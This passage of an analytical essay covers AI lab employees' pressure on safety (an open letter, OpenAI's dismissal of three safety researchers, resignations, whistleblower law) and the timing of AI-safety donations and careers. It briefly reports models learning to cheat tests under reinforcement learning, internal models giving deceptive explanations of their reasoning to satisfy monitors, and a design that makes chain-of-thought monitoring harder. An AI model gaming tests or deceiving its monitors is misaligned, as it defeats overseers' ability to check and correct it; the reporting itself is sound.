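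The letter is weaker evidence of staff pressure than it appears from these numbers, because many of the signatories' bosses signed too. They included Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements in support, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The letter also contained no requests to the signatories' employers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks this is why so many people could sign.

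The signatories wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the ChatGPT team, valued the letter mainly because it made people's concern common knowledge.

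People can become more willing to state a view once they know others share it. Suppose ten researchers privately favour a slowdown. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak only after one colleague has, the third after two, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first leaves before speaking, nobody speaks, even though the other nine still favour a slowdown. A letter with over a thousand signatures lets all of them see at once that many others agree.

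### Disputes over whether to keep training

By November, some employees wanted more than the letter had asked for. According to Mint, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI and reported that researchers and executives disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes another proposal, to keep future frontier models for internal use.

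The employees had two main technical worries. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, which can teach it to cheat, and the most capable internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back releases even if that hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both companies therefore moved some way towards what the worried employees wanted. But Axios's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many employees wanted a halt, or whether their arguments led to either decision.

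### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been pressing the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read these steps for signs of deception or a harmful plan, and they learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes some information through the same layers of the model twice, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI's safety report on Astra acknowledges that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki responded that the depth of Astra's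 computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics worry more about future models that might reuse their layers many times.

In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack and complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

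On 1 September the news site The Information described Astra's new design, and OpenAI later began an inquiry into the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR. The investigators found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the messaging app Signal. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. They and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information.

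The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak's job included communicating with METR, and OpenAI told him the problem was how he had done it. It told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

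OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. It also says its inquiry found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they have described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It has not said publicly what the breach was. The company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

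Wiblin thinks the differing reasons suggest a pretext, but those reasons would also fit a single leak inquiry that found a different violation in each case. OpenAI's silence doesn't settle the question, because employers often keep personnel matters private, and one that had retaliated would have good reason not to admit it.

The remaining staff can't tell which account is true either, and some may soon have to decide whether to raise their own concerns. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. If other staff were waiting to hear from the three, as in the example of the ten researchers, the dismissals may have silenced people who were never at risk of losing their jobs.

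After their dismissal, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve monitorability, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The three also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, which is a better test of OpenAI's sincerity. If OpenAI publishes such rules and then tolerates staff who use them to criticise it, the remaining researchers will have some reason to believe its account.

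### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of its compute over four years. Less than a year later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, as Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI* reported. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research.

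The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 5% of the total over the four years, and 2.5% in the final year. Leike's account suggests that the team had trouble getting even this smaller share, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing how much the team received.

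Other safety staff left at about the same time. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

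The departures also exposed OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred people who left from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars. Lider's *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost* reports that Kokotajlo confirmed giving up a very large sum by refusing. Altman then admitted that the exit papers contained a clause on cancelling equity and said the company was already changing it. OpenAI later removed the ban on criticism and released former employees from it, according to CDR.cz's *Pracovníci AI požadují silnější ochranu oznamovatelů rizik*.

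In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter seeking broader protection for staff who raise concerns about risk. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, accept open criticism from staff, set up an anonymous way to report dangers, and promise not to retaliate.

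### Coxon and Robinson resign

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

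After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two senior researchers there publicly supported parts of his account without leaving. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this public support distinguished Coxon's resignation from earlier ones. Both researchers were replying directly to Coxon, so their statements are the clearest effect of his resignation.

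David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned about three weeks later. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never knowingly met a colleague who had worked on making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to hire such people, and to build much more capable systems only once scientists could ensure that those systems behave safely when nobody is watching. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI has not announced that it will recruit from aviation and nuclear power, though it would be easy to check whether it does.

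### Which changes did employees cause?

Several changes followed these protests, but the protests may not have caused them. Employees deserve more credit for a change when it is the specific thing they asked for and nothing else explains it well.

| Change | Reason to credit employees | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: OpenAI drops its exit terms | Former staff exposed the terms, at great expense to Kokotajlo | Altman said a revision was under way |
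| July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic support tools for pacing | The open letter asked for exactly this | The Hugging Face attack; executives already agreed |
| September 2026: both companies promise to let in outside evaluators | Coxon had resigned five days earlier | METR's August report on the attack |
| Autumn 2026: OpenAI tries out embedded evaluators | The dismissed researchers urged it to keep its promise | It made the promise before dismissing them |
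| November 2026: Anthropic delays training | Some employees wanted a halt | Incidents involving its own models |

Only the first case is close to clear evidence that employees can change what an AI company does. The terms were private, OpenAI benefited from them, and it dropped them soon after they became public. Even if OpenAI had already begun revising them, the publicity probably made the revision faster and more thorough.

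What happened later in September is harder to credit to Coxon. Hindustan Times notes that Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing AI development after he resigned, but in July Amodei had already signed the letter and Altman had said that developers might have to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training before Coxon left, while they investigated their models' break-ins. His resignation may have affected when Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and it brought the subject to the attention of politicians and the public.

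Employees also influenced one another in ways the table doesn't show. Korbak helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and without cooperative staff at OpenAI, outsiders might have learned much less about it. Coxon says METR's report was a turning point for him. He then resigned, which prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak.

### What weakens insiders

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which employees typically earn in instalments over four years. Someone with a $2 million grant who leaves after 18 months gives up $1.25 million of it, or $3.75 million if the share price has tripled since the grant. OpenAI's 2024 terms were unusual because they put at risk shares that people had already earned. Losing unearned shares is an ordinary consequence of leaving, so public outrage is unlikely to change it. Anthropic's listing will make it easier for employees to sell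 the shares they have earned and become financially independent, but a rising share price gives them more to lose by leaving early.

Confidentiality weakens critics in another way. A company has good reason to hide the design of its models from competitors, but the design also determines whether anyone can read the model's reasoning. So the fired researchers couldn't explain their main worry in detail without revealing a trade secret. Outside evaluators face the same problem. Anthropic has given METR's staff almost the same access as employees, but told its staff not to discuss model architectures with them. METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from its pilot there.

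People can also gradually come to accept their employer's reasoning, especially if their income and relationships with colleagues depend on it. Hirschman described how organisations can tame internal critics by giving them a recognised role as objectors, so that everyone expects their objections and discounts them. It is hard to measure how often this happens at AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models early and learning from their use. He says he should have realised that people would use the phrase to excuse sloppiness. He may have changed his mind because he left OpenAI, but the models becoming more dangerous could also explain the change.

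When cautious employees leave, the cautious employees who stay have fewer allies. Transformer notes that Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and one other colleague apparently did not sign the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return, and all four had left OpenAI within about six months. Hiring can also shrink a cautious group's share of the staff, even if nobody leaves. Suppose 300 of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 would have supported a costly pause. If they all stayed and no new employee agreed with them, their share would have fallen from 32% to under 6% by September 2026.

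Employees who leave don't always take their skills out of the field. Leike joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on alignment. But a safety researcher who moves to a more careful developer leaves the less careful one with even fewer people who would object.

### What strengthens insiders

Employees have power mainly because they are hard to replace. A developer can buy more chips, but it can't quickly replace fifty researchers who know how its systems work. In 2023, OpenAI staff showed how much a credible threat of mass resignation can achieve, although their aim was to bring Sam Altman back as chief executive. Safety staff on their own have less leverage, because a company can still train and sell its next model without them.

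A company also needs a good reputation to recruit. Wiblin thinks AI companies fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. Politicians can add to that pressure. After the October dismissals, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter has no legal force, but it gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about dismissing another critic.

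Whistleblower law gives some employees firmer protection. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

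These rules meet some of the demands in the 2024 letter, but they don't cover many of the people and conversations in this history. They protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a model-training researcher like Coxon. They also don't protect disclosures to journalists or to nonprofits such as METR. Balesni's conversations with his own managers might be protected, but anything he told Greenblatt would not be.

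### Influence as a reason to join

Wiblin wants more staff to object loudly, and sometimes to resign and speak in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort people have put into it. He argues that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that AI is advancing too quickly to wait for legislation. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, he urged the company's employees to tell it that the proposal was bad.

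His argument is convincing for people who already work at a developer. They have already faced most of the drawbacks of joining, and an honest objection usually takes little of their time, though the October dismissals suggest that they could lose their jobs over it. But the argument doesn't show that anyone should take a job in order to object. New employees have little standing, and they gain more by doing their jobs well, which in most jobs means helping the company build or sell more capable models.

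A rough calculation suggests that such a person would need more influence than the average signatory of the open letter had. If the 1,386 signatories deserved all the credit for Anthropic's six-week training delay, and the delay slowed the whole field by six weeks, each would have gained the world about 44 minutes on average. Both assumptions are far too generous. Even so, 44 minutes would make up for only about half of the harm done by an average capabilities worker, who by the earlier estimate brings dangerous capabilities forward by 1.3 hours over five years.

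Coxon probably had far more influence than average, and few people who join an AI developer can expect their resignation to draw as much attention as his did. He had also spent three years improving how AI companies train their models. Safety researchers can try to change a company without doing that kind of work. Korbak, Balesni and Wang did useful work in their own jobs while they tried to change OpenAI, and that work would still have had value if nobody had listened to their objections.

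## Is it better to give now or later?

How much good a donation or a year of work does depends on when it happens. A donor can give $10,000 today or invest it and give more in a few years, and a student can look for an AI safety job now or train first. Waiting may bring more money, more skill and a better understanding of the risks, but dangerous AI may arrive in the meantime.

### Early work and late work

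In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people are nearsighted about distant dangers. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk, a problem that other people would have solved anyway, or one that later tools make much easier to solve. He thought such research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

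Other kinds of work are more useful early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if someone corrects it sooner. New skills last for the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting early could lead to a hundred hours of other people's work. Some research must start early because each step depends on the one before, so extra staff can't make up for a late start. Ord was unsure how many years such research needs.

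He therefore recommended that, in the decade that ended in 2024, more effort go to steering and enlarging the field, and that more of the research on specific risks be left until later. He also relied on a survey in which the typical expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. By his reasoning, anyone who now expects it much sooner should favour direct work on specific risks.

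Ord's advice depends on a rough idea of the date, which nobody has. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if AI comes late, many people will have had decades to make it safe. If it comes early, only people already in the field can help, so each makes a larger difference. He compared extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with extra work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that:

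**Value of early-arrival work ÷ value of late-arrival work = relative likelihood × relative fit × relative neglect**

Fit means how well today's work will suit the problem when it comes. Neglect is the total work the late problem will receive, divided by the total for the early one. He assumed that each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra unit of work is worth half as much in a field twice the size.

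His colleagues' median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, even though an early arrival was about a fifth as likely. When he assumed instead that work done today attracts more work later, the ratio fell to 0.66. These figures came from between five and eight people, whose estimates of neglect ranged from 1.4 to 30. Varying neglect across that range changes the first ratio from about 0.5 to 10.

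This supports spreading effort across the dates when AI might arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that detailed plans using today's techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon, while building a safety community in China is more valuable if AI takes longer. But building such a community takes a long time, so putting it off has a downside even if AI comes late.

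### Patient donors

The economist Philip Trammell makes the best-known case for waiting. He argued in an interview, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), that donors who invest their money can give more later and know more about how to use it. At a 5% return after inflation, $1 grows to about $131 in a century. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing everything, the expected amount is still about $48.

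How quickly a donor should spend depends on their discount rate, the rate at which they give less weight to later benefits. If each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, a donor acting alone should spend a share of their remaining money each year equal to their discount rate. For example, a donor with a discount rate of 5% would spend 5% of what remains each year.

Donors usually share a cause with others, which widens the gap between when patient and impatient donors spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models two funders who pay for the same good. In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient one pays for everything afterwards. The patient funder has no reason to add to early spending because it already seems too high to them. The impatient funder can then spend even faster,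 knowing that the patient one will pay later.

Trammell's model has no end date, but money for AI safety may stop being useful at some point. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives and makes further safety spending useless. A dollar invested at a 5% return then becomes an expected 84 cents of usable money after a year, so waiting is worse than giving now.

### A spending schedule for AI safety

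*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. The funder wants to be as well prepared as possible by the time AGI arrives, but doesn't know when that will be.

| Input | Cook and Corlouer's guess |
|---|---|
| Money available in 2022 | $4 billion |
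| Growth of unspent money | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% |
| Doubling yearly spending on research | Adds to research 23% faster |
| Doubling yearly spending on influence | Adds to influence 15% faster |
| Time for half of past research to lose its value | About 23 years |
| Time for half of past influence to fade | About 2.8 years |
| Discount rate, mainly for other catastrophes | 2% a year |

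In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A little preparation barely helps, further preparation helps a lot, and eventually more adds almost nothing. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was usually between 5% and 35% of capital a year. It was about 35% if safety is hard and AGI has even odds of arriving by 2030, and about 12% if safety is moderately difficult and AGI has even odds of arriving by 2040. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39% in one short-timeline case, but by less than 2% in the case where safety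 is hard and AGI has even odds of arriving by 2050.

The model's roughly 40 inputs are very uncertain, and Cook says he spent only about five minutes on some of them. The model also assumes that spending doesn't change when AGI arrives, and it handles research by outsiders poorly, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model in which faster spending is also better when AGI is close, but the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. The model's creator doesn't trust it either. The best rates in the two models differ by up to sevenfold, so donors can't use either model to decide what percentage to give.

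### A rule for waiting

An individual donor can use a simpler test. Suppose a dollar given today does one unit of good. If the donor invests it, it grows to G dollars. C is the chance that the money can still help by then, and V is the good that each later dollar does compared with a dollar today. Waiting is better only if

**G × C × V > 1**

Suppose a donor's shares gain 50% while spending on AI safety rises fivefold, and the value of each extra dollar falls in proportion, to a fifth. Then G is 1.5 and V is 0.2, so giving later does 30% as much good as giving now, before accounting for the chance that the money comes too late. The table includes an 80% chance that the money arrives in time and varies the other assumptions.

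| Assumption about later dollars | G | C | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field grows fivefold, value falls in proportion | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Field grows fivefold, value falls more slowly | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Field grows fivefold, but later research is four times as useful | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Field does not grow | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The second row uses the same exponent of 0.3 as the earlier estimates of one worker's effect. The third row puts a lot of weight on the nearsightedness Ord describes, and giving now is still slightly better than waiting. The donor's forecast of how much others will give therefore matters more than the return on the shares, unless that return is enormous.

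C should also include the chance that the donor actually gives the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL. A donor with an 80% chance of being in time and an 80% chance of following through should set C at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

Learning makes money kept for later more valuable. One commentator imagines a donor who values $1 for a favourite project now as much as $1.70 for it in a year. If the money had to go to that project, the donor would need a return above 70% to justify waiting. But in a year the donor may have found a better project, so $1.40 with no restrictions might be worth as much as $1.70 tied to today's favourite, and a return above 40% would then be enough.

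The rule applies to the next dollar, not to all of a donor's money at once. As someone gives more this year, the best projects become fully funded and the next dollar does less good, so a large donor will usually do best by spreading gifts over several years.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). By 23 November the price was $87.64. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' shares at the price from the latest private funding round, which works out at about $59 each. Someone who held shares from that round until 23 November therefore gained about 49%, close to the 50% in the example.

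| Source of giving | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Each founder | Up to a year after the listing, with some shares free sooner |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 | Anthropic has not explained the fund's governance | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion at $95 | Each employee | Mostly from spring 2027 |
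| Company match | $53 billion at $95 | Follows the employees' pledges | As employees donate |

In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges to donate 80% of their shares "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders would lose little control by giving the shares away. Sataua explains that a founder who keeps 2% of the shares they held at the listing can still help direct the founders' special voting share.

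Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October, amid growing public hostility to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The fund started with 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. By Anthropic's own count, the fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*).

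About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The estimated $53 billion match on $23 billion of pledges implies that longer-serving staff made about two-thirds of the pledges by value.

Very little of this money is available yet. A lockup prevents most holders from selling until as late as mid-May 2027, 180 days after the listing, though it could end earlier, once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Employees can also donate shares to donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but have no annual payout requirement, so a gift an employee makes next spring could take years to reach a working charity.

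### The share for AI safety

None of these sources appears to have a published figure for AI safety. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews suggesting that the money will probably go to safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and also funds global health and animal welfare. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

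If philanthropists now spend $500 million a year on AI safety, the fivefold growth in the example, to $2.5 billion, would take roughly an extra $2 billion a year, or $10 billion over five years. That is about 13% of the $76 billion in employee pledges and company matching. Giving that share to AI safety seems possible, since many of these employees work on it or worry about it, but they could easily prefer other causes. The model of future donations described at the start gives a much higher figure, but mostly from 2028 onwards.

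If so, Trammell's two funders have a close parallel today. The Anthropic donors are in effect the patient funder, because they can't yet sell their shares. A donor with cash can spend it now and leave later needs for the Anthropic donors to fund. Coefficient Giving has said it wants to spend faster, partly because it expects so much new philanthropy.

### Selling developer shares to donate now

Before the listing, some AI safety advocates urged people with shares in frontier developers to sell and donate most of what they had set aside for AI safety. They expected far more money to arrive within a year or two and thought good projects were already going unfunded. They also argued that the benefits of an early gift can grow over time. A nonprofit that hires a good manager this year can train more staff next year, and a policy group needs time to earn legislators' trust before an accident creates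 demand for new laws.

Their main example was policy, where they estimated that safety advocates were spending around $10 million a year to influence American policy, while AI industry figures planned to spend over $100 million opposing regulation. Anthropic has since given $40 million in one year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. If other advocates' spending stayed at $10 million, a $1 million gift would have fallen from a tenth of advocates' annual spending to a fiftieth. This supports the prediction that waiting would make each dollar matter less, at least in policy.

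Others replied that donors will know more in a year. One donor had put much of his wealth into a donor-advised fund, then concluded that the best opportunities were political groups the fund couldn't support. His mistake was committing the money to one kind of recipient before investigating the options. A defender of early giving answered that the donor might have learned about political groups sooner if he had tried to donate directly. A donor can learn more by making a small gift and then checking carefully than by waiting.

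Another critic doubted that the money was coming. This critic had expected many new donors after hundreds of experts signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but few appeared. The listing has weakened that doubt, though the founders can still revoke their pledges and a fall in the share price would reduce the value of every gift.

Employees who can't sell until spring can still give from savings now and replace the money later, though it's worth checking first how this affects matching. With a three-for-one match, pledging one share gives charity four. If Anthropic does not match cash gifts, cash is the better choice only if each dollar does more than four times as much good as each dollar charity receives from stock.

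### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse. For AI safety, these are usually shares in AI developers or chipmakers. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows and the donor has more money to address it.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares triple in value if progress is fast and halve if it is slow, while another investment returns 1.75 times the original in both cases, so their average returns are the same. If a donated dollar does two units of good when progress is fast and one when it is slow, each dollar invested in AI shares produces 3.25 units on average, compared with about 2.6 for the other investment. Holding AI shares as a hedge does more good because they return the most when money is most useful.

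But the same boom makes other donors rich. If it brings in so much money that an extra dollar does only half a unit of good, the AI shares produce 1 unit and the other investment produces 1.3. Fast progress also leaves less time to spend the gains. So much AI safety money already depends on Anthropic's share price that another donor with the same shares would do little to protect the field if the price fell. A donor whose wealth held up in that case would help more.

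A single company's shares are also an imperfect hedge. On 23 November the Nasdaq index rose about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. If an AI disaster led to strict limits on training, developers' shares would probably drop just as governments became most willing to listen to safety groups. Holding shares in several AI and chip companies reduces a donor's dependence on one company, but not the risk of a drop after a disaster.

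### Can the field absorb more money?

Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Cook and Corlouer thought in 2022 that AI safety funders had too few people to vet applications and too few projects that could grow. If this is still true, a large influx of money in 2028 could sit unspent or pay for weak projects.

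Organisations can only hire and train so fast. If a safety nonprofit with 20 staff can grow by 50% a year without losing quality, it can reach 45 staff in two years and about 100 in four. Money that arrives in two years can't immediately raise the number to 100. If an early grant lets the nonprofit start growing a year sooner, it will be 50% larger when that money arrives. This is a strong reason to give now, provided the growth would not have happened anyway.

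GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has prepared in this way. It spent months identifying what would limit its growth, and this year it found investment for a supply chain that can provide many more phones. Safety groups would instead need to prepare people, especially grantmakers and experienced research managers, which takes much longer than supplying phones.

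Donors could also fund higher salaries. One person who left the field wrote that many safety nonprofits pay under $120,000, too little to raise children in San Francisco. A grantmaker objected that some good researchers can't get even small sums. The grantmaker described a £10,000 grant that paid for six months of training and led to one of the most popular posts on a leading research forum. Both uses of money could help, but higher salaries mainly attract people who have other offers and would do less for people with none, whom small grants can help.

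### Grantees that depend on developer shares

A safety group funded by gifts of Anthropic shares may hesitate to criticise Anthropic, even if no donor asks for anything in return. Suppose it holds $10 million in the company's shares and is about to publish a report that could reduce the share price by 10%. Publishing could cost the group $1 million and reduce its donors' future gifts. If the group sold donated shares as soon as it received them, it would avoid the first loss, but future gifts would still be at risk.

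The Associated Press reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, have moved their early Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they don't profit personally. This removes one conflict of interest, but how much the nonprofit can give still depends on Anthropic's share price.

Donors can also influence the field through the groups they choose. Anthropic employees may sincerely prefer organisations that share the company's view that careful developers should stay at the frontier. Groups that want all frontier training to stop might then grow more slowly than the rest, even if no one intends to silence them. A donor with no ties to a developer can do unusual good by funding these groups, regardless of how total spending changes.

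The Public Benefit Fund raises the clearest problem because Anthropic wholly owns it. A nonprofit that takes the fund's money and evaluates Claude would have to judge its own funder. Employee gifts are somewhat safer because thousands of people decide separately, although they still own shares in Anthropic. Some nonprofits have refused this kind of money. The Horizon Institute, which places technology experts in American government, at one time did not accept donations from AI industry employees.

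Relying on one source of funding is risky even without a conflict of interest. Many groups that expected money from Bankman-Fried lost it when FTX collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Relying on hundreds of Anthropic donors carries the same risk if all their gifts shrink when Anthropic's share price falls.

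### Joining now or training first

The same reasoning applies to careers, with skill in place of money. Suppose someone can do 1 unit of safety work a year now, 2 units a year after two years of training, or 3 units a year after five. The table shows how much work each choice produces before dangerous AI arrives, assuming the person does no safety work while training.

| Years until dangerous AI | Start now | Train for two years | Train for five years |
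|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 15 | 15 | 26 | 30 |

Two years of training is worthwhile only if more than four years remain before human-level AI arrives, and five years of training is better than two only if more than eleven remain. Ord advised people to train early, but he was writing when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. The case for a long doctorate now depends on human-level AI arriving late, unless the student can do useful safety research along the way.

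Uncertainty about when AI will arrive makes the choice closer. If three years and fifteen years are equally likely, five years of training produces 15 units on average, two years of training 14, and starting now 9. But Cotton-Barratt's argument implies that work counts for more if AI comes early, because fewer people will have had time to help. Multiplying his median estimates for fit and neglect gives a factor of fifteen. If each unit is worth fifteen times as much in the three-year case, starting now produces the equivalent of 30 units, two years of training 28, and five years 15. His estimates concerned much longer periods, so fifteen may be far too high, and with a factor of five, two years of training would produce the most.

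Many people can avoid the choice by learning on the job. A junior researcher at a safety nonprofit produces research while training, and can change direction if AI advances faster or slower than expected. This requires someone experienced to learn from, which is another reason for donors to fund research managers before the field grows.

Some people plan to build skills by working on capabilities at a frontier developer and then move into safety. By the earlier estimates, two years of average capabilities work makes dangerous AI arrive about half an hour sooner, which less than three months of average safety work could offset. The greater danger is that they never move, because unvested shares and new friendships give them reasons to stay. Someone who can already get a safety job that teaches the same skills has little reason to work on capabilities first.

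## When is support worth giving, and to whom?

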